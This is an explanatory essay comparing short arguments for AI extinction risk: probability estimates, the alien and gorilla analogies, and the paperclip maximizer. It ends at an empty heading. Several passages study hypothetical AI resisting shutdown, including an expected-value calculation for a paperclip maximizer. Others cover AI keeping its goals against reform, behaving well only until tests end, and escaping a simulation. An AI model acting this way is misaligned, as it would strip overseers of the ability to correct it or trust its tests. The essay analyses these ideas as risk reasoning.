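Three published short cases illustrate this: Linch's four-step argument, *The Basic Case For Doom*, and Lovre's two-premise argument in *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger*.

| Argument | Stated premises | Main gaps | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovre | AI will probably bring faster and greater change than our species has ever seen; such change is hard to steer precisely | How far off course we would go, and whether we could recover | The change could be extremely bad for human flourishing |
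| *The Basic Case For Doom* | We will build superintelligence; it will have long-term goals; we won't be able to align it; an unaligned agent will kill everyone or do something similarly bad | How wrong the goals must be, and why nobody stops the AI in time | There is a "non-trivial chance" that AI kills everyone in the next few decades |
| Linch | Companies are building AI that will surpass us at nearly all tasks that matter economically or militarily; many such systems will seek goals; we can't specify or verify what they will want or do | How different the goals must be, and whether anyone could stop the systems | "This can all end very badly" |

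Lovre complains that arguments about extinction often assume far too much without saying so, and tries to assume as little as possible. This succeeds in one respect, because the argument doesn't assume that AI systems have goals of their own and so covers dangers that the others leave out. Powerful nations, companies, individuals and AIs may all want different things, and their struggle could end terribly even if every machine obeyed its owner.

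But the first of Lovre's two premises is very strong. It predicts that AI will quickly bring more change than the whole of human history so far. Someone who expects AI to be about as important as electricity would reject this premise but might still think AI is dangerous. Lovre could assume much less and keep the same conclusion, because a very bad outcome is *possible* as long as such rapid change *might* happen and might go badly.

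The title also overstates what the argument shows. A "nontrivial" danger must have a probability that isn't tiny, but Lovre says the argument isn't meant to imply anything about how likely extinction is. The second premise doesn't help, because change that is hard to steer *precisely* may go only slightly wrong, just as a driver with loose steering is more likely to scrape the curb than to go off a cliff. The modest conclusion requires only that extinction be possible.

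Linch's case has the same mismatch. Its "four steps" are three premises and a conclusion. The premises are about what *will* happen or what we *cannot* do, while the conclusion is only about what *can* happen. If the premises are right, they seem to support a stronger conclusion. If Linch wants only the weaker one, "may well" would have been enough in place of "will".

Some of that confidence is a matter of style. The author told readers that the article deliberately leaves out many of the signs of uncertainty in the author's usual writing, because it would be more enjoyable to read that way. The heading of the first step says that AI "will become better than humans" at almost everything that matters, but the text says that the companies will "probably" succeed, provided nobody stops them. A footnote says we should be highly confused about the timing, which could be three years or thirty.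 Readers who see only the headings will judge a more confident claim than the article defends.

There is a similar problem with how different the AI's goals would be. Linch first describes them as "at least somewhat different" from ours, then as "different enough", and finally as "slightly different". "Different enough" makes the argument work by definition, since it means different enough to cause a catastrophe. The other two descriptions are much easier to accept, but they need the further premise that a small difference would be fatal, which Linch does not defend separately. The conclusion also grows stronger by the end, where Linch writes that the *default* outcome of living with far more capable beings that want different things is that "you don't get what you want."

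### Length without extra premises

In a companion post, Linch (2026) criticizes other introductions for including too many details, relying on overcomplicated analogies and arguing with insiders. Linch admits to not entirely avoiding the first and third faults. The article was planned at 1,000 to 1,200 words but came to about 2,500, which Linch concedes is longer than the "simplest case" perhaps ought to be.

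Most of the extra words don't weaken the argument, because they support its premises rather than add new ones. Linch uses the example of a factory to show that companies and governments will want AI that seeks goals. An AI adviser that tells you how to run the factory is useful, but an AI that handles the logistics, improves the layout and hires the workers is more useful. Armies have a similar reason to prefer a drone that can make its own plans over one that has to wait for a slow human. A reader who finds the factory example far-fetched could still accept the premise because of the drones, or because companies already sell AI agents that write software on their own.

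Some details make the conclusion more probable. Linch suggests that AI systems might kill us to prevent us from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of other activity, as bats died in the first Gulf War. Only one of these has to happen for the conclusion to hold, so adding another possibility can only raise its probability. This differs from adding a claim that must be true along with all the others, which can only lower the probability of the whole set. A long argument with many alternatives can therefore be stronger than a short one that relies on a single route.

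### Putting numbers on the steps

*The Basic Case For Doom* is the only one of the three that estimates the probability of catastrophe. It asks readers whether any of its four premises seems ridiculous, then calculates that giving each one 50 percent makes the chance that AI kills everyone 1/16, or about 6 percent. The author's own estimates also multiply to about 6 percent: 50 percent for superintelligence in the next decade, 60 percent for long-term goals, 30 percent for a failure of alignment, and 70 percent for the AI killing everyone. The author would bet on survival, but compares the risk to letting a five-year-old drive you on the freeway, which you might also survive.

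Asking whether the premises are ridiculous can't support an estimate like the post's 6 percent. A claim with a probability of 20 percent isn't ridiculous, and four of those multiply to 0.0016, or 1 in 625. People would disagree about whether that is trivial, but it is about forty times smaller than the post's estimate. The result depends entirely on the probability assigned to each premise, and calling a premise "not ridiculous" doesn't determine that probability.

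The numbers must also be conditional. If each premise has a 50 percent chance on its own, the uncertainties add up to 2, so the rule about sums guarantees nothing. Suppose companies give AI long-term goals only in futures where they have learned to align it. "It has long-term goals" and "we can't align it" could then each have a 50 percent chance, but they would never be true together, so the probability that all four premises hold would be zero. If instead the same futures made all four true, the probability would be 50 percent. The figure of 1/16 is right if each 50 percent takes the earlier premises as given. This is probably the intended meaning, since the second premise is about the superintelligence in the first.

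Even then, the estimate is low for its conclusion, because the author's 50 percent chance of superintelligence covers the next decade, while the conclusion covers the next few decades. If we raise that figure to 90 percent for the longer period and leave the others unchanged, the product rises from 6 percent to 11 percent. One reader thought 50 percent was too high and gave superintelligence less than a 10 percent chance in the next decade. That objection is harder to maintain after AI's recent results in mathematics, although the reader doubted that progress so far was progress toward superintelligence.

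The same reader thought that humans might use AI to do catastrophic harm without any misalignment, and called it perhaps ten times as risky as nuclear weapons. The reader rejects two of the four premises and is still very worried about AI, which shows why the product is only a lower bound.

A more serious objection, from another reader, is that the post treats alignment as all or nothing. Car safety, by comparison, improves bit by bit, and nobody expects to "solve" it once and for all. If "unaligned" covers even minor flaws, the third premise is very probable, but the fourth, that an unaligned AI would kill everyone, becomes much less likely. If "unaligned" means having goals that would lead the AI to kill us, the fourth premise becomes likely and the third less so. Both premises have to use the same definition, so the argument can't combine the high probability from each.

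The fourth premise also combines three claims: that the AI would have reason to kill us, that it would be able to, and that nobody would prevent it. If these are independent and each has a probability of 90 percent, the probability that all three are true is 73 percent, close to the author's 70. An estimate that looks moderately cautious therefore requires a good deal of confidence in each claim.

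Splitting an argument up can mislead as badly as packing it together. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy", and Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, thinks that a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog commits it. The review lists five ways we might escape:

- Nobody ever builds the dangerous kind of AI (10 percent).
- Ordinary training makes it safe (70 percent).
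- Better methods make it safe if ordinary training doesn't (70 percent).
- People notice the danger and shut the AI down (60 percent).
- The AI turns out to be unable to defeat us (20 percent).

Multiplying the chances that each escape fails gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 percent.

Harms first objects that people rarely adjust their estimates enough from one stage to the next. By the fourth stage, two sets of safety methods are assumed to have failed. Alignment must be hard in that world, and the AI may be good at hiding its faults, so a 60 percent chance of catching it could be too hopeful. Bentham's Bulldog replies, in a passage Harms quotes, that each estimate already assumes the earlier ways of avoiding catastrophe have failed. Harms answers that people can tell themselves they are assuming this without actually adjusting their estimates for it.

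The second objection is that the list leaves out other routes to disaster. Bentham's Bulldog separately puts the chance of catastrophe through human misuse of AI at about 8 percent. If the two risks don't overlap, the total is about 10 percent, roughly four times the figure from the five stages. The third objection is that people tend to choose middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost any event look unlikely.

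Harms shows that the same trick can make survival look improbable. To survive superintelligence for the next hundred years, we have to survive it in 2026, in 2027, and so on. If you know little about 2093, a 99 percent chance of surviving that year sounds reasonable. But a 99 percent chance each year gives us only a 37 percent chance of surviving all hundred. People will tend to find either doom or survival improbable if they divide the path to it into many steps.

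This is a good reason to distrust a probability that comes only from the number of steps, though it doesn't show that 2.6 percent is wrong. Bentham's Bulldog is right that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all. The best check is to estimate the overall probability in more than one way, such as with the steps merged and then separate, and to find out why the answers differ.

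### Fewer things to dispute

The blogger dynomight, whose short case compares AI to the arrival of very intelligent aliens, defends brevity on practical grounds. Dynomight is looking for the scenario that needs the fewest assumptions and is hardest to dispute, rather than the most likely route to disaster. When a reader suggested adding that AI could reproduce, dynomight agreed that this would make the scenario more worrying but thought it would increase the "surface area of disagreement". Some people would reject the whole comparison, replying that AI needs enormous amounts of computing power that nobody can supply quickly.

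The reader then proposed that the AI could improve itself. dynomight found this plausible too, but pointed out that an AI of that ability might appear only at the end of a long process of self-improvement, when it could hardly get any better without new hardware and human help.

Using fewer premises is sensible for anyone who has to defend an argument to a skeptic. If the case requires AI to reproduce, everyone who doubts that it will has a reason to reject the case. A writer could instead present reproduction as an extra reason for worry, one that would make things worse but that the original argument doesn't need. Still, skeptics tend to attack whichever claim looks weakest, even if the conclusion doesn't depend on it, so there is a good reason to leave reproduction out of a short version.

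People can easily accept an argument that is hard to dispute without changing their minds about anything. Another reader told dynomight that the question of whether the risk is greater than zero was too black and white, since there is always some risk of anything. The reader wanted to know how large the risk is and over what period, what we could do about it and at what cost, and how it compares with other risks and with the benefits of AI. Nuclear breeder reactors, for example, could help spread nuclear weapons but could also provide a huge amount of energy and limit global warming, so we can't decide whether to build one just by showing that it could lead to a war.

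dynomight agreed. The minimal argument is fine as an intellectual exercise, but anyone who uses it to support a particular policy has to compare the risks with the rewards. Dynomight personally thinks the risk is large enough to justify spending significant resources on it, though without being sure how to spend them, and says that the minimal argument definitely doesn't imply this.

The value of a safety program depends on the size of the risk. A program that cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth would lower it by 0.6 percentage points if the risk were 6 percent, but by only one in ten million if it were one in a million. A government might gladly pay billions for the first reduction and nothing for the second, even though catastrophe is possible in both cases.

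Lovre draws practical advice from the mere possibility that AI will turn out very badly, and most of it is easy to accept. Lovre wants governments and AI companies that respond sanely to surprises, a deeper understanding of the technology, peace and the rule of law, all of which would be worth having even if AI were harmless. But that possibility isn't enough to choose between more specific proposals. Lovre suggests, very speculatively, that we might need a lot of AIs wiser than today's humans to help us through the transition, while Linch hopes public pressure will lead to an international slowdown or pause until we have better assurance of safety. To choose between these, we would need to know how hard it is to build a wise AI and how likely a pause is to hold.

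## The comparison with an alien arrival

Several short cases, including dynomight's brief story, compare advanced AI to the arrival of a more intelligent species. The comparison lets readers set aside their opinions about computers and consider how we would treat a very clever stranger. But the best-known versions describe different strangers and support different conclusions.

### Who arrives

In 2014 Stuart Russell and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, asked newspaper readers to suppose that a superior alien civilization sent a message promising to arrive in a few decades. They wrote that we would hardly tell the aliens to call when they got here, yet the world was treating AI more or less that way. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell retold this as an exchange of emails in which the aliens give thirty to fifty years' notice and humanity sends an out-of-office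 reply.

This is an argument for preparing whether or not the aliens are hostile, since a sensible government would get ready for friendly visitors too. But how much to prepare depends on how soon they will land. In his review *Russell's Human Compatible* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson quotes Russell's timeline of "say eighty years" and interprets him as asking only for a few people to look into the problem. In *The Problem*, MIRI is uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. Assigning a few researchers might be a reasonable response if such AI is eighty years away, but not if it could arrive that soon.

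Dynomight's essay, *Y'all are over-complicating these AI-risk arguments* (October 2025), describes a ship carrying thirty aliens. They are small, weak and unarmed, they bring no new technology, they breed about as fast as humans do, and no other ships are coming. But each has an IQ of 300. Dynomight asks whether you would be *sure* that their arrival would turn out fine.

Dynomight's story is meant to show that intelligence is worrying even without any other advantage. Hawking warned in 2010 that a visit from aliens might go as badly for humans as Columbus's landing did for the Native Americans. Columbus was no more intelligent than they were, but he had guns, diseases and more ships on the way. Dynomight's aliens have none of those advantages, but they are more intelligent than humans.

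An IQ of 300 doesn't mean much beyond "far smarter than anyone", because IQ scores rank people against each other. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, in a discussion mirrored on frontpage, pointed out that with the world's current population the scale stops at about 196. A bigger problem is that the aliens in the story have more than intelligence. Dynomight is talking about AI that "wants things" and makes long-term plans, and aliens who cross space in a ship obviously do both. Anyone who accepts the comparison has therefore accepted that the newcomers have goals, which was a separate step in the longer argument.

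Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replaces the aliens with people. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, supposes that a country of 50 million people appears somewhere in about 2027, all of them much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman. This is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei asks what a national security adviser should worry about, and gives five answers:

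- The country may have hostile goals and be strong enough to dominate the world.
- It may follow instructions, and terrorists may give it some.
- A dictator or a company may control it and use it to seize power.
- It may be peaceful but put huge numbers of people out of work.
- It may change the world so quickly that other things break.

Only the first worry requires the geniuses to have goals of their own, so Amodei's version is the broadest of the alien comparisons. Someone who thinks AI will always do as it's told can still accept it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) listed it among the essay's specific warnings. Quartz counted twelve uses of the phrase and read the essay partly as a sales pitch by a chief executive who wants society to restrain a technology his own company is racing to build. That is a reason to be careful with Amodei's claim that such AI could be one or two years away,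 which investors like to hear, but it has no bearing on whether such a country would be dangerous.

The last version, which Russell calls the gorilla problem, involves no visitors. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise to the line that led to humans, and the gorillas' future now depends on what we do. Richard Ngo, in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), called the general form the "second species argument", because humanity could end up as only the second most powerful species. Ord's comparison of humans with chimpanzees relies on the same reasoning.

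People cleared gorillas' forests for farms and timber, not out of hatred for gorillas. Mountain gorillas have recovered from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than a thousand, but only because people decided to protect them. A species that depends on another's decisions in this way has lost power over its own future, even if it never dies out.

Intelligence alone did not enable humans to endanger gorillas, which weakens the comparison. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, and for nearly all of that time it was no great threat to gorillas. This history supports Grace's doubt that intelligence brings much power without accumulated knowledge. But an AI that learns from human writing gets much of that knowledge at the start, so the history is less comforting than it sounds.

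### How AI differs from the aliens

Dynomight's thirty aliens are the most useful ones to compare with AI, because they have so few advantages.

| How AI differs | Effect on the danger | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People build it | Safer | We can influence its goals, or decide not to build it |
| It learns from human writing | Could go either way | It picks up our kindness and our cruelty |
| Developers inspect it before release | Safer | They can find faults early, if the tests reveal them |
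| Companies sell it | Could go either way | Customers want obedience, including customers with bad aims |
| It improves in steps | Safer | Weaker models give us practice, if the steps are small enough |
| It runs on hardware people own | Safer at first | The owners can switch it off until they depend on it |
| Anyone with the hardware can copy it | More dangerous | Its numbers can grow almost at once |
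| It thinks fast | More dangerous | People have less time to respond |
| It works in many places at once | More dangerous | It doesn't have to gain access to our institutions |

Russell acknowledges the first difference in *Human Compatible*, noting that we have some say over AI but wouldn't over aliens. Russell's own proposal depends on this difference, since nobody could program aliens who were already on their way. In an interview with Aventine, Russell argued for programming a fundamental uncertainty into superintelligent machines so that they serve us. The idea is that a machine that isn't sure what people want has a reason to ask them and to let them correct it.

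But developers have less control over how an AI turns out than the word "build" suggests, much as a dog breeder has less control over a puppy than a carpenter has over a table. Like Soares, Amodei describes training as closer to "growing" a system than to building one, and he admits that many things can go wrong.

One Hacker News commenter accepted that the two risks were about equal and concluded that we should take neither seriously. The commenter argued that we can't prepare for aliens we know nothing about, but could if we had a blueprint of their biology, or of a related species with an IQ of 50. With AI we have something like the related species, because researchers can closely study today's models, which are probably the ancestors of whatever comes next. So although the objection is a good reason not to spend much on alien defense, it supports spending money on AI safety.

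### Strangers who have read our books

AI should also be less strange than aliens, because it learns from what humans have written. Amodei reports that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", and that later training seems mostly to select among them. He uses this to argue against the prediction that training will inevitably produce power-seeking machines. In his view, that prediction wrongly assumes that an AI will pursue one narrow goal with perfect consistency.

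In his reply, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei is at his weakest when criticizing people who are more worried than he is, and sometimes attacks a straw man. The complaint is fair when applied to the word "inevitable". Someone can think a disaster is likely without thinking it is certain, and evidence about personas is a much better answer to the belief that it is certain than to the belief that it is likely.

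Humanlike motives aren't necessarily safe either. Columbus had human motives, and his arrival was disastrous for the people already living in the Americas. Amodei points out that the training material includes many stories in which AI rebels against humanity, and a model might learn from them how an AI is supposed to behave. It might also take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humans deserve to die because they eat animals.

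If instrumental convergence is right, a newcomer will seek safety and resources whatever its background. *The Extraterrestrial Hypothesis*, a philosophy paper, applies this reasoning to actual aliens. It argues that an advanced civilization would want to remove threats and gather information, and might therefore come to Earth and watch us while staying hidden. Some people use the same reasoning to predict conquest, so knowing that a newcomer wants to survive doesn't tell us much about what it will do to us unless we also know what threatens it and what its options are.

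### Tests, customers and small steps

A developer can test a model in thousands of invented situations before releasing it, whereas nobody could examine aliens before they landed. This testing is less useful if the model behaves differently after release. Amodei warns that a fault could arise in training and not show up in testing, because models are known to act differently in different circumstances. Aliens would pose a similar problem, since their behavior at official meetings might not show how they behave elsewhere.

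Gradual improvement should help too. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a slow case in which AI reaches average human intelligence around 2070. For the next fifty years, some people are still smarter than the machines and can work with them as equals, test them repeatedly and build institutions for cooperation. In its faster cases, people lose most of that time.

Progress so far looks more like the faster cases. Amodei recalls that three years before his essay, AI struggled with elementary school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code. By January 2026, some of the best engineers he knew were handing over almost all their coding to it. People could still learn something from each model before the next one arrived, but they had months rather than decades to do it.

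Companies also have a commercial reason to make AI obedient, since few people will pay for an assistant that ignores them. One commenter in the frontpage discussion said that making language models serve human interests is big business. Aliens would have no such reason to please us. But another commenter thought a better story would have the aliens arrive under the control of a government or a terrorist group. This is close to Amodei's second and third worries, and obedience makes both worse.

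A third commenter replied that an AI with its own motives is a separate problem from an obedient AI with a wicked owner. That's right, and dynomight's story covers only the first. Someone who answers the story with "but the AI will do what we tell it" has found a real gap in the comparison, but an obedient AI could still be dangerous if its owner is wicked.

### Numbers and time

One reader answered dynomight that the aliens would probably be fine for two hundred years, but that the risk would grow as their population approached about 100,000. The reader thought the aliens might help with more urgent dangers in the meantime. In the long run, the reader expected humans to modify themselves and the aliens until the two were roughly equal in ability.

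The reader may even be too pessimistic about the aliens. To grow from 30 to 100,000 in two hundred years, they would have to double their numbers every 17 years. At 2 percent a year, close to the fastest the world's human population has ever grown, they would take about 410 years. Humanity would have centuries to get to know them and to change its mind.

There would be no such delay with AI. Amodei expects the computers used to train a powerful model to be able to run millions of copies of it. The copies would also share any fault in the original, whereas thirty aliens might disagree with each other.

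Dynomight left copying and self-improvement out of the story to give skeptics less to dispute, but this also made it less worrying to at least one reader. A Hacker News commenter who thought AI was riskier in many ways didn't find the aliens frightening at all, because there were only thirty of them and no more were coming. When another commenter suggested that somebody rich would soon start cloning them, the first agreed that this made the story scarier.

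Speed shortens the time further. The AI in Amodei's definition works at 10 to 100 times human speed, and the adviser in his story assumes the country can take ten mental actions for each of ours. At that rate, 50 million geniuses would do 500 million years of thinking in a year, and the two years it took to pass a law would feel to them like twenty. But Amodei notes that the physical world may hold them back. Bacteria in a dish don't grow faster when a scientist thinks faster, so the advantage would be greatest in areas like software and persuasion.

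Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) illustrates an AI's speed by putting humans in its position. The stars begin to change brightness one at a time, and people realize that someone is sending them a message. They decode it, work out the physics of the senders' world, and escape from the simulation the senders have kept them in. Most readers will side with the humans, so the escape seems reasonable and even admirable. The story shows well why a clever prisoner might try to escape. It isn't evidence that a real escape would be as easy, because Yudkowsky decided how much the humans could learn from a few flickering stars.

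### Turning it off

Another difference seems to settle the matter in our favor. A commenter in the frontpage discussion objected that an AI, unlike an alien, is a computer program, which we can easily terminate.

Others gave two answers. The first was that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and then brought it back because users complained. The model hadn't schemed to save itself, and didn't need to, because people liked it. The second was that we are connecting AI to systems such as electricity and transport, and once those systems rely on it, switching it off will hurt the people who need them.

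Someone else pointed out that AI depends on chip factories, power stations and cables all over the world, so a collapse of civilization would end it within months. The reply was that most of humanity would die too. The dependence still offers some protection, because until machines can run the chip factories themselves, an AI that wants to survive has a strong reason to keep the workers alive.

Another question is how the newcomers would get any power. One skeptic granted that AI could reach an IQ of 300 but said that this gets you nothing without status or influence. Many startups are made up of very intelligent people who can't sell a $20 subscription. This is a good objection to the idea that intelligence alone is dangerous, and it would apply to the aliens for at least their first few weeks. It applies less well to AI, which already talks to many millions of people. Companies are also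 eager to put AI in charge of things, and each time they do, humanity gives up a little of its initial control.

### What is left of the comparison

Dynomight suspects that people who truly accept that such an AI might appear are almost always at least somewhat worried. The replies only partly support this. Many people dismissed the premise. One called today's AI "a fancy guessing algorithm", which was a poor reason to doubt what AI would do in thirty years and looks worse after its recent results in mathematics. But the skeptic with the startups accepted the premise and worried instead about the people who use AI, and the reader with the two-hundred-year estimate accepted even the aliens fairly calmly. These two disagree with dynomight about what intelligence can do, and how fast, rather than about whether it will arrive.

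Another commenter complained that the word "alien" suggests invasion and slaughter, and that these associations are what persuade people. The complaint is reasonable, but we can test it with Amodei's version, which has no invaders. He allows that the geniuses' motives could be anything from completely obedient to "strange and alien", and a security adviser who didn't know which would still be alarmed. The comparison does need the assumption that AI is somebody rather than something. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* argues for this directly, calling general AI a new kind of entity with its own capacity for goal-oriented behavior rather than another tool. People who reject this assumption should also reject the comparisons with aliens and gorillas, but they still have to deal with four of Amodei's five worries.

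Russell's version holds up best. Most of the differences that make AI safer than aliens help only if people use them. Someone has to design tests, act on the results, remain able to switch systems off, and leave enough time between models. Copying and speed need no such effort, because they come with the technology. The differences therefore weaken the prediction that AI will defeat us but strengthen the case for preparing, because we could do much more to prepare for AI than for aliens.

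## The paperclip maximizer and how it is misread

The paperclip maximizer is an imaginary AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which is powerful enough to use the whole planet to do it. Readers often misunderstand it, partly because the two writers who made it famous used it to make different points.

### Paperclips and squiggles

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, used the paperclip example twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He first used it to argue that machines needn't have humanlike motives. A superintelligence might serve humanity with no wish to rebel, or its only goal might be something arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would then resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, he used the example to describe an accident in which a well-meaning team of programmers makes a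 big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into places for making paperclips.

The paper is more hopeful than its most famous example suggests. Bostrom thought a superintelligence could help end disease and poverty, and concluded that building one carefully but as soon as possible would probably minimize the overall risk.

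Bostrom returned to the subject in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, describes two ways for a goal to go wrong. In "perverse instantiation", the AI does what people asked for in a way they would hate. The IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, gives Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make people smile and does so by paralyzing their faces. In "infrastructure profusion", the AI spends most of the world's resources on facilities that serve its goal, as the paperclip maximizer does. Even an AI that wants only ten paperclips might do this, because it can always become a little more certain that there are ten.

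In March 2003, a few months before Bostrom presented the paper at a conference, Yudkowsky wrote to a public futurist mailing list about a "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Bostrom may already have written the paper by then, so the dates don't show who thought of the example first.

Yudkowsky has since explained that he had a different accident in mind, in which nobody asks for paperclips. People try to give an AI some other goal, but it ends up with one that looks random to us, and tiny molecules shaped like paperclips happen to satisfy that goal most efficiently. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry by Multicore, Dixon-Luinenburg and Raemon on a wiki for alignment researchers, calls these molecules "squiggles" and explains that many people had assumed the AI was told to make paperclips. Those readers saw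 a failure of *outer* alignment (choosing the right goal for the AI), whereas Yudkowsky meant a failure of *inner* alignment (getting the AI to adopt the goal its makers chose).

The new name is useful, but people who learned the story from Bostrom didn't misread it, since the 2003 paper blames the designers of the goal system. The evidence that Yudkowsky's version came first is also weak. In 2023 he offered $200 for an early message that describes the molecules, and searches of the old mailing lists haven't found one.

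### Why the machine wants the whole planet

In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky precisely defines the machine as one that values each paperclip in proportion to how long it lasts and adds up these values over the lifetime of the universe. Given two actions, it always prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips. It values the billionth paperclip as much as the first, so it never has enough.

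The rest of the paperclip maximizer's behavior follows from its goal. It tries to get more metal and energy because they can become paperclips, and it does whatever science will help. It also keeps its goal, like the Go machine that wouldn't give up Go. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) sets out the two general claims behind the example, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence.

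In 2003 Bostrom used the point that agents tend to keep their goals to reassure people. He argued that a true friend wants to go on caring about you, so a superintelligence that started out friendly wouldn't deliberately become unfriendly. The same reasoning implies that a paperclip maximizer would be very hard to reform.

The machine comes into conflict with humans without having any feelings about them. Both wiki entries repeat the line that the AI neither loves nor hates people, but has other uses for their atoms. This is slightly misleading, because all human bodies together weigh less than a trillionth as much as the Earth and would hardly be worth collecting as raw material. The better reasons to expect conflict are that we live on top of the resources the machine would use, use some of them ourselves, and might switch it off.

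A small calculation shows why a paperclip maximizer would resist being switched off. Suppose it has made a million paperclips and would have a trillion if it kept running. If it lets people shut it down, the million survive. If it resists, it has a 1 percent chance of winning, and if it loses, people melt down the million as well. Resisting still yields an expected 10 billion paperclips, far more than the million it would keep by shutting down.

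A machine with a more modest goal wants only for at least ten paperclips to exist. It has made ten but thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it miscounted. It also has a 1 percent chance of winning, which would let it make sure of its ten, and it loses everything if it fails.

| Goal | Result of allowing shutdown | Expected result of resisting |
|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | 1 million paperclips | 0.01 × 1 trillion = 10 billion paperclips |
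| At least ten paperclips | 99.9999 percent chance of success | 1 percent chance of success |

The first machine resists because it expects resisting to produce ten thousand times as many paperclips. It would resist at any chance of winning better than one in a million. The second machine lets people switch it off, and would resist only if its chance of winning was better than 99.9999 percent. A limited goal therefore makes a machine much safer when people can probably defeat it. The limit gives almost no protection against a machine that is practically certain to win, which is why Bostrom worried even about a goal of ten paperclips.

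Neither machine has its own survival as a goal. The first would help people replace it with a model that would make two trillion paperclips.

The example shows that a harmless-sounding goal can be dangerous when a powerful enough system pursues it without limit. It assumes a machine with enormous ability and one unlimited goal, so it doesn't show that anyone is likely to build one. Bostrom noted in 2003 that the argument that an agent will try to keep its goals applies to a machine with a clearly identified top goal, and may not apply to humans, whose drives compete with each other. Whether real AI systems will be more like the machine or more like us depends on how people train them, and we can't learn that from the example.

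### Forecasts, orders, stupidity and factories

Some readers take the story as a forecast and reply that nobody would be so foolish. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker agrees that a machine designed only to make paperclips might wreak havoc, and says this is why no one would build it. He is probably right about that machine. But as Multicore and colleagues explain, paperclips are a good example precisely because nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximizer and nobody has strong feelings about paperclips. If the goal were to cure cancer, readers might be distracted by how much they want the cure, even though an AI whose only goal was to eliminate cancer could succeed by killing everyone who might get it.

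People who work on alignment also use the phrase more loosely. According to a comment on Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, someone who says your AI will become a paperclip maximizer may just mean that it will pursue a goal that isn't very close to what humans want. That claim *is* a forecast, and it needs its own evidence about how AI systems get their goals.

Another common reading is that the danger lies in a badly worded order. Arun's *Let's make paperclips!* introduces the story as a thought experiment about "poorly specified" AI, in which someone gives a capable system the single objective of making as many paperclips as possible. This suggests the easy solution of adding "without hurting anyone" to the order. Better wording might help in Bostrom's version, but not in the squiggle version, where the AI never adopts the goal in the order. Suppose a company rewards an AI for giving good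 medical advice, and the good advice in its training nearly always sounds confident. The AI might end up caring about sounding confident instead. Rewriting its instructions would not change what it cares about.

Bostrom already thought in 2003 that wording a request well was one of the easier problems, because we could ask the superintelligence to work out what we really intended. But this works only if the superintelligence wants to help us, so people have to get its basic motives right first.

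We can call the paperclip maximizer's goal stupid, but we can't infer from it how well the machine would plan or fight. Multicore and colleagues admit that the machine's behavior looks more like "super-stupidity" than superintelligence, and answer that it *would* be stupid for a human. A woman who made paperclips until she starved would give up her health, her friends and nearly everything else she wanted, whereas the machine has no other goals to sacrifice.

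Finally, the reasoning in the story also applies to goals other than manufacturing. An AI whose only goal was to prove a theorem might turn everything within reach into computers. The computer game *Paperclips* may have strengthened the impression that the story is about factories. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* describes how the player starts by clicking a button to make one paperclip, goes on to play the stock market, and eventually converts the universe. In the sentence after the one about paperclip factories, Bostrom worries that a superintelligence could create a world we would now think desirable, but in which something essential to human flourishing has been lost for good. Such a world might contain no factories, and it would be much harder to recognize as a disaster.

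### Wouldn't it know what we meant?

Pinker made a more interesting objection a year earlier, in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018). He called the paperclip story and similar stories "self-refuting" because they need both the humans and the AI to be brilliant and foolish at once. The humans can design an all-powerful machine but put it in charge of the universe without testing it, and the machine can rewire brains but causes havoc through elementary misunderstandings. Pinker argues that intelligence includes understanding what a speaker intends and choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals, and that only a robot in a television comedy would respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it.

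The standard reply is that understanding a wish is different from sharing it. *Superintelligence 12* discusses this objection using the example of an AI that has to make people smile, and answers that the AI does know what its programmers meant, but its goal is to produce smiles, not to do what they meant. Similarly, a con artist may understand his victim's hopes better than her own family does and use that understanding to rob her.

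Pinker makes most of this reply himself. Earlier in the same article, he criticizes people who confuse intelligence with motivation, and says that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". By the same reasoning, a machine could be smart enough to know what we want without wanting it. Intelligence can help a machine balance the goals it has, but a paperclip maximizer has only one, and intelligence won't give it the others. Pinker could answer that engineers would build in the other goals. They might, but then we would be safe because the engineers had succeeded at alignment, not because the machine was intelligent.

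In a note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky complains that people attribute to him the weaker argument that a superintelligence would find it hard to understand human values. He denies ever having argued this. In the original post, someone uses a wishing device, which isn't an AI, to get their mother out of a burning building, and the device does so by blowing the building up. The example is meant to show how much information it takes to describe what we want. Yudkowsky thinks this matters because developers have to get all of that information into what the AI *wants*, however well the AI understands it.

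Pinker's point about testing is stronger than his point about misunderstanding. Engineers do test machines before relying on them, and they would reject a crude paperclip maximizer that started melting down furniture to make paperclips. But a machine clever enough to know how its testers want it to behave could behave that way until the tests were over. Testing is therefore most useful when the system is too weak to do this, or when testers can examine its inner workings as well as its behavior.

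### Machines that understand English

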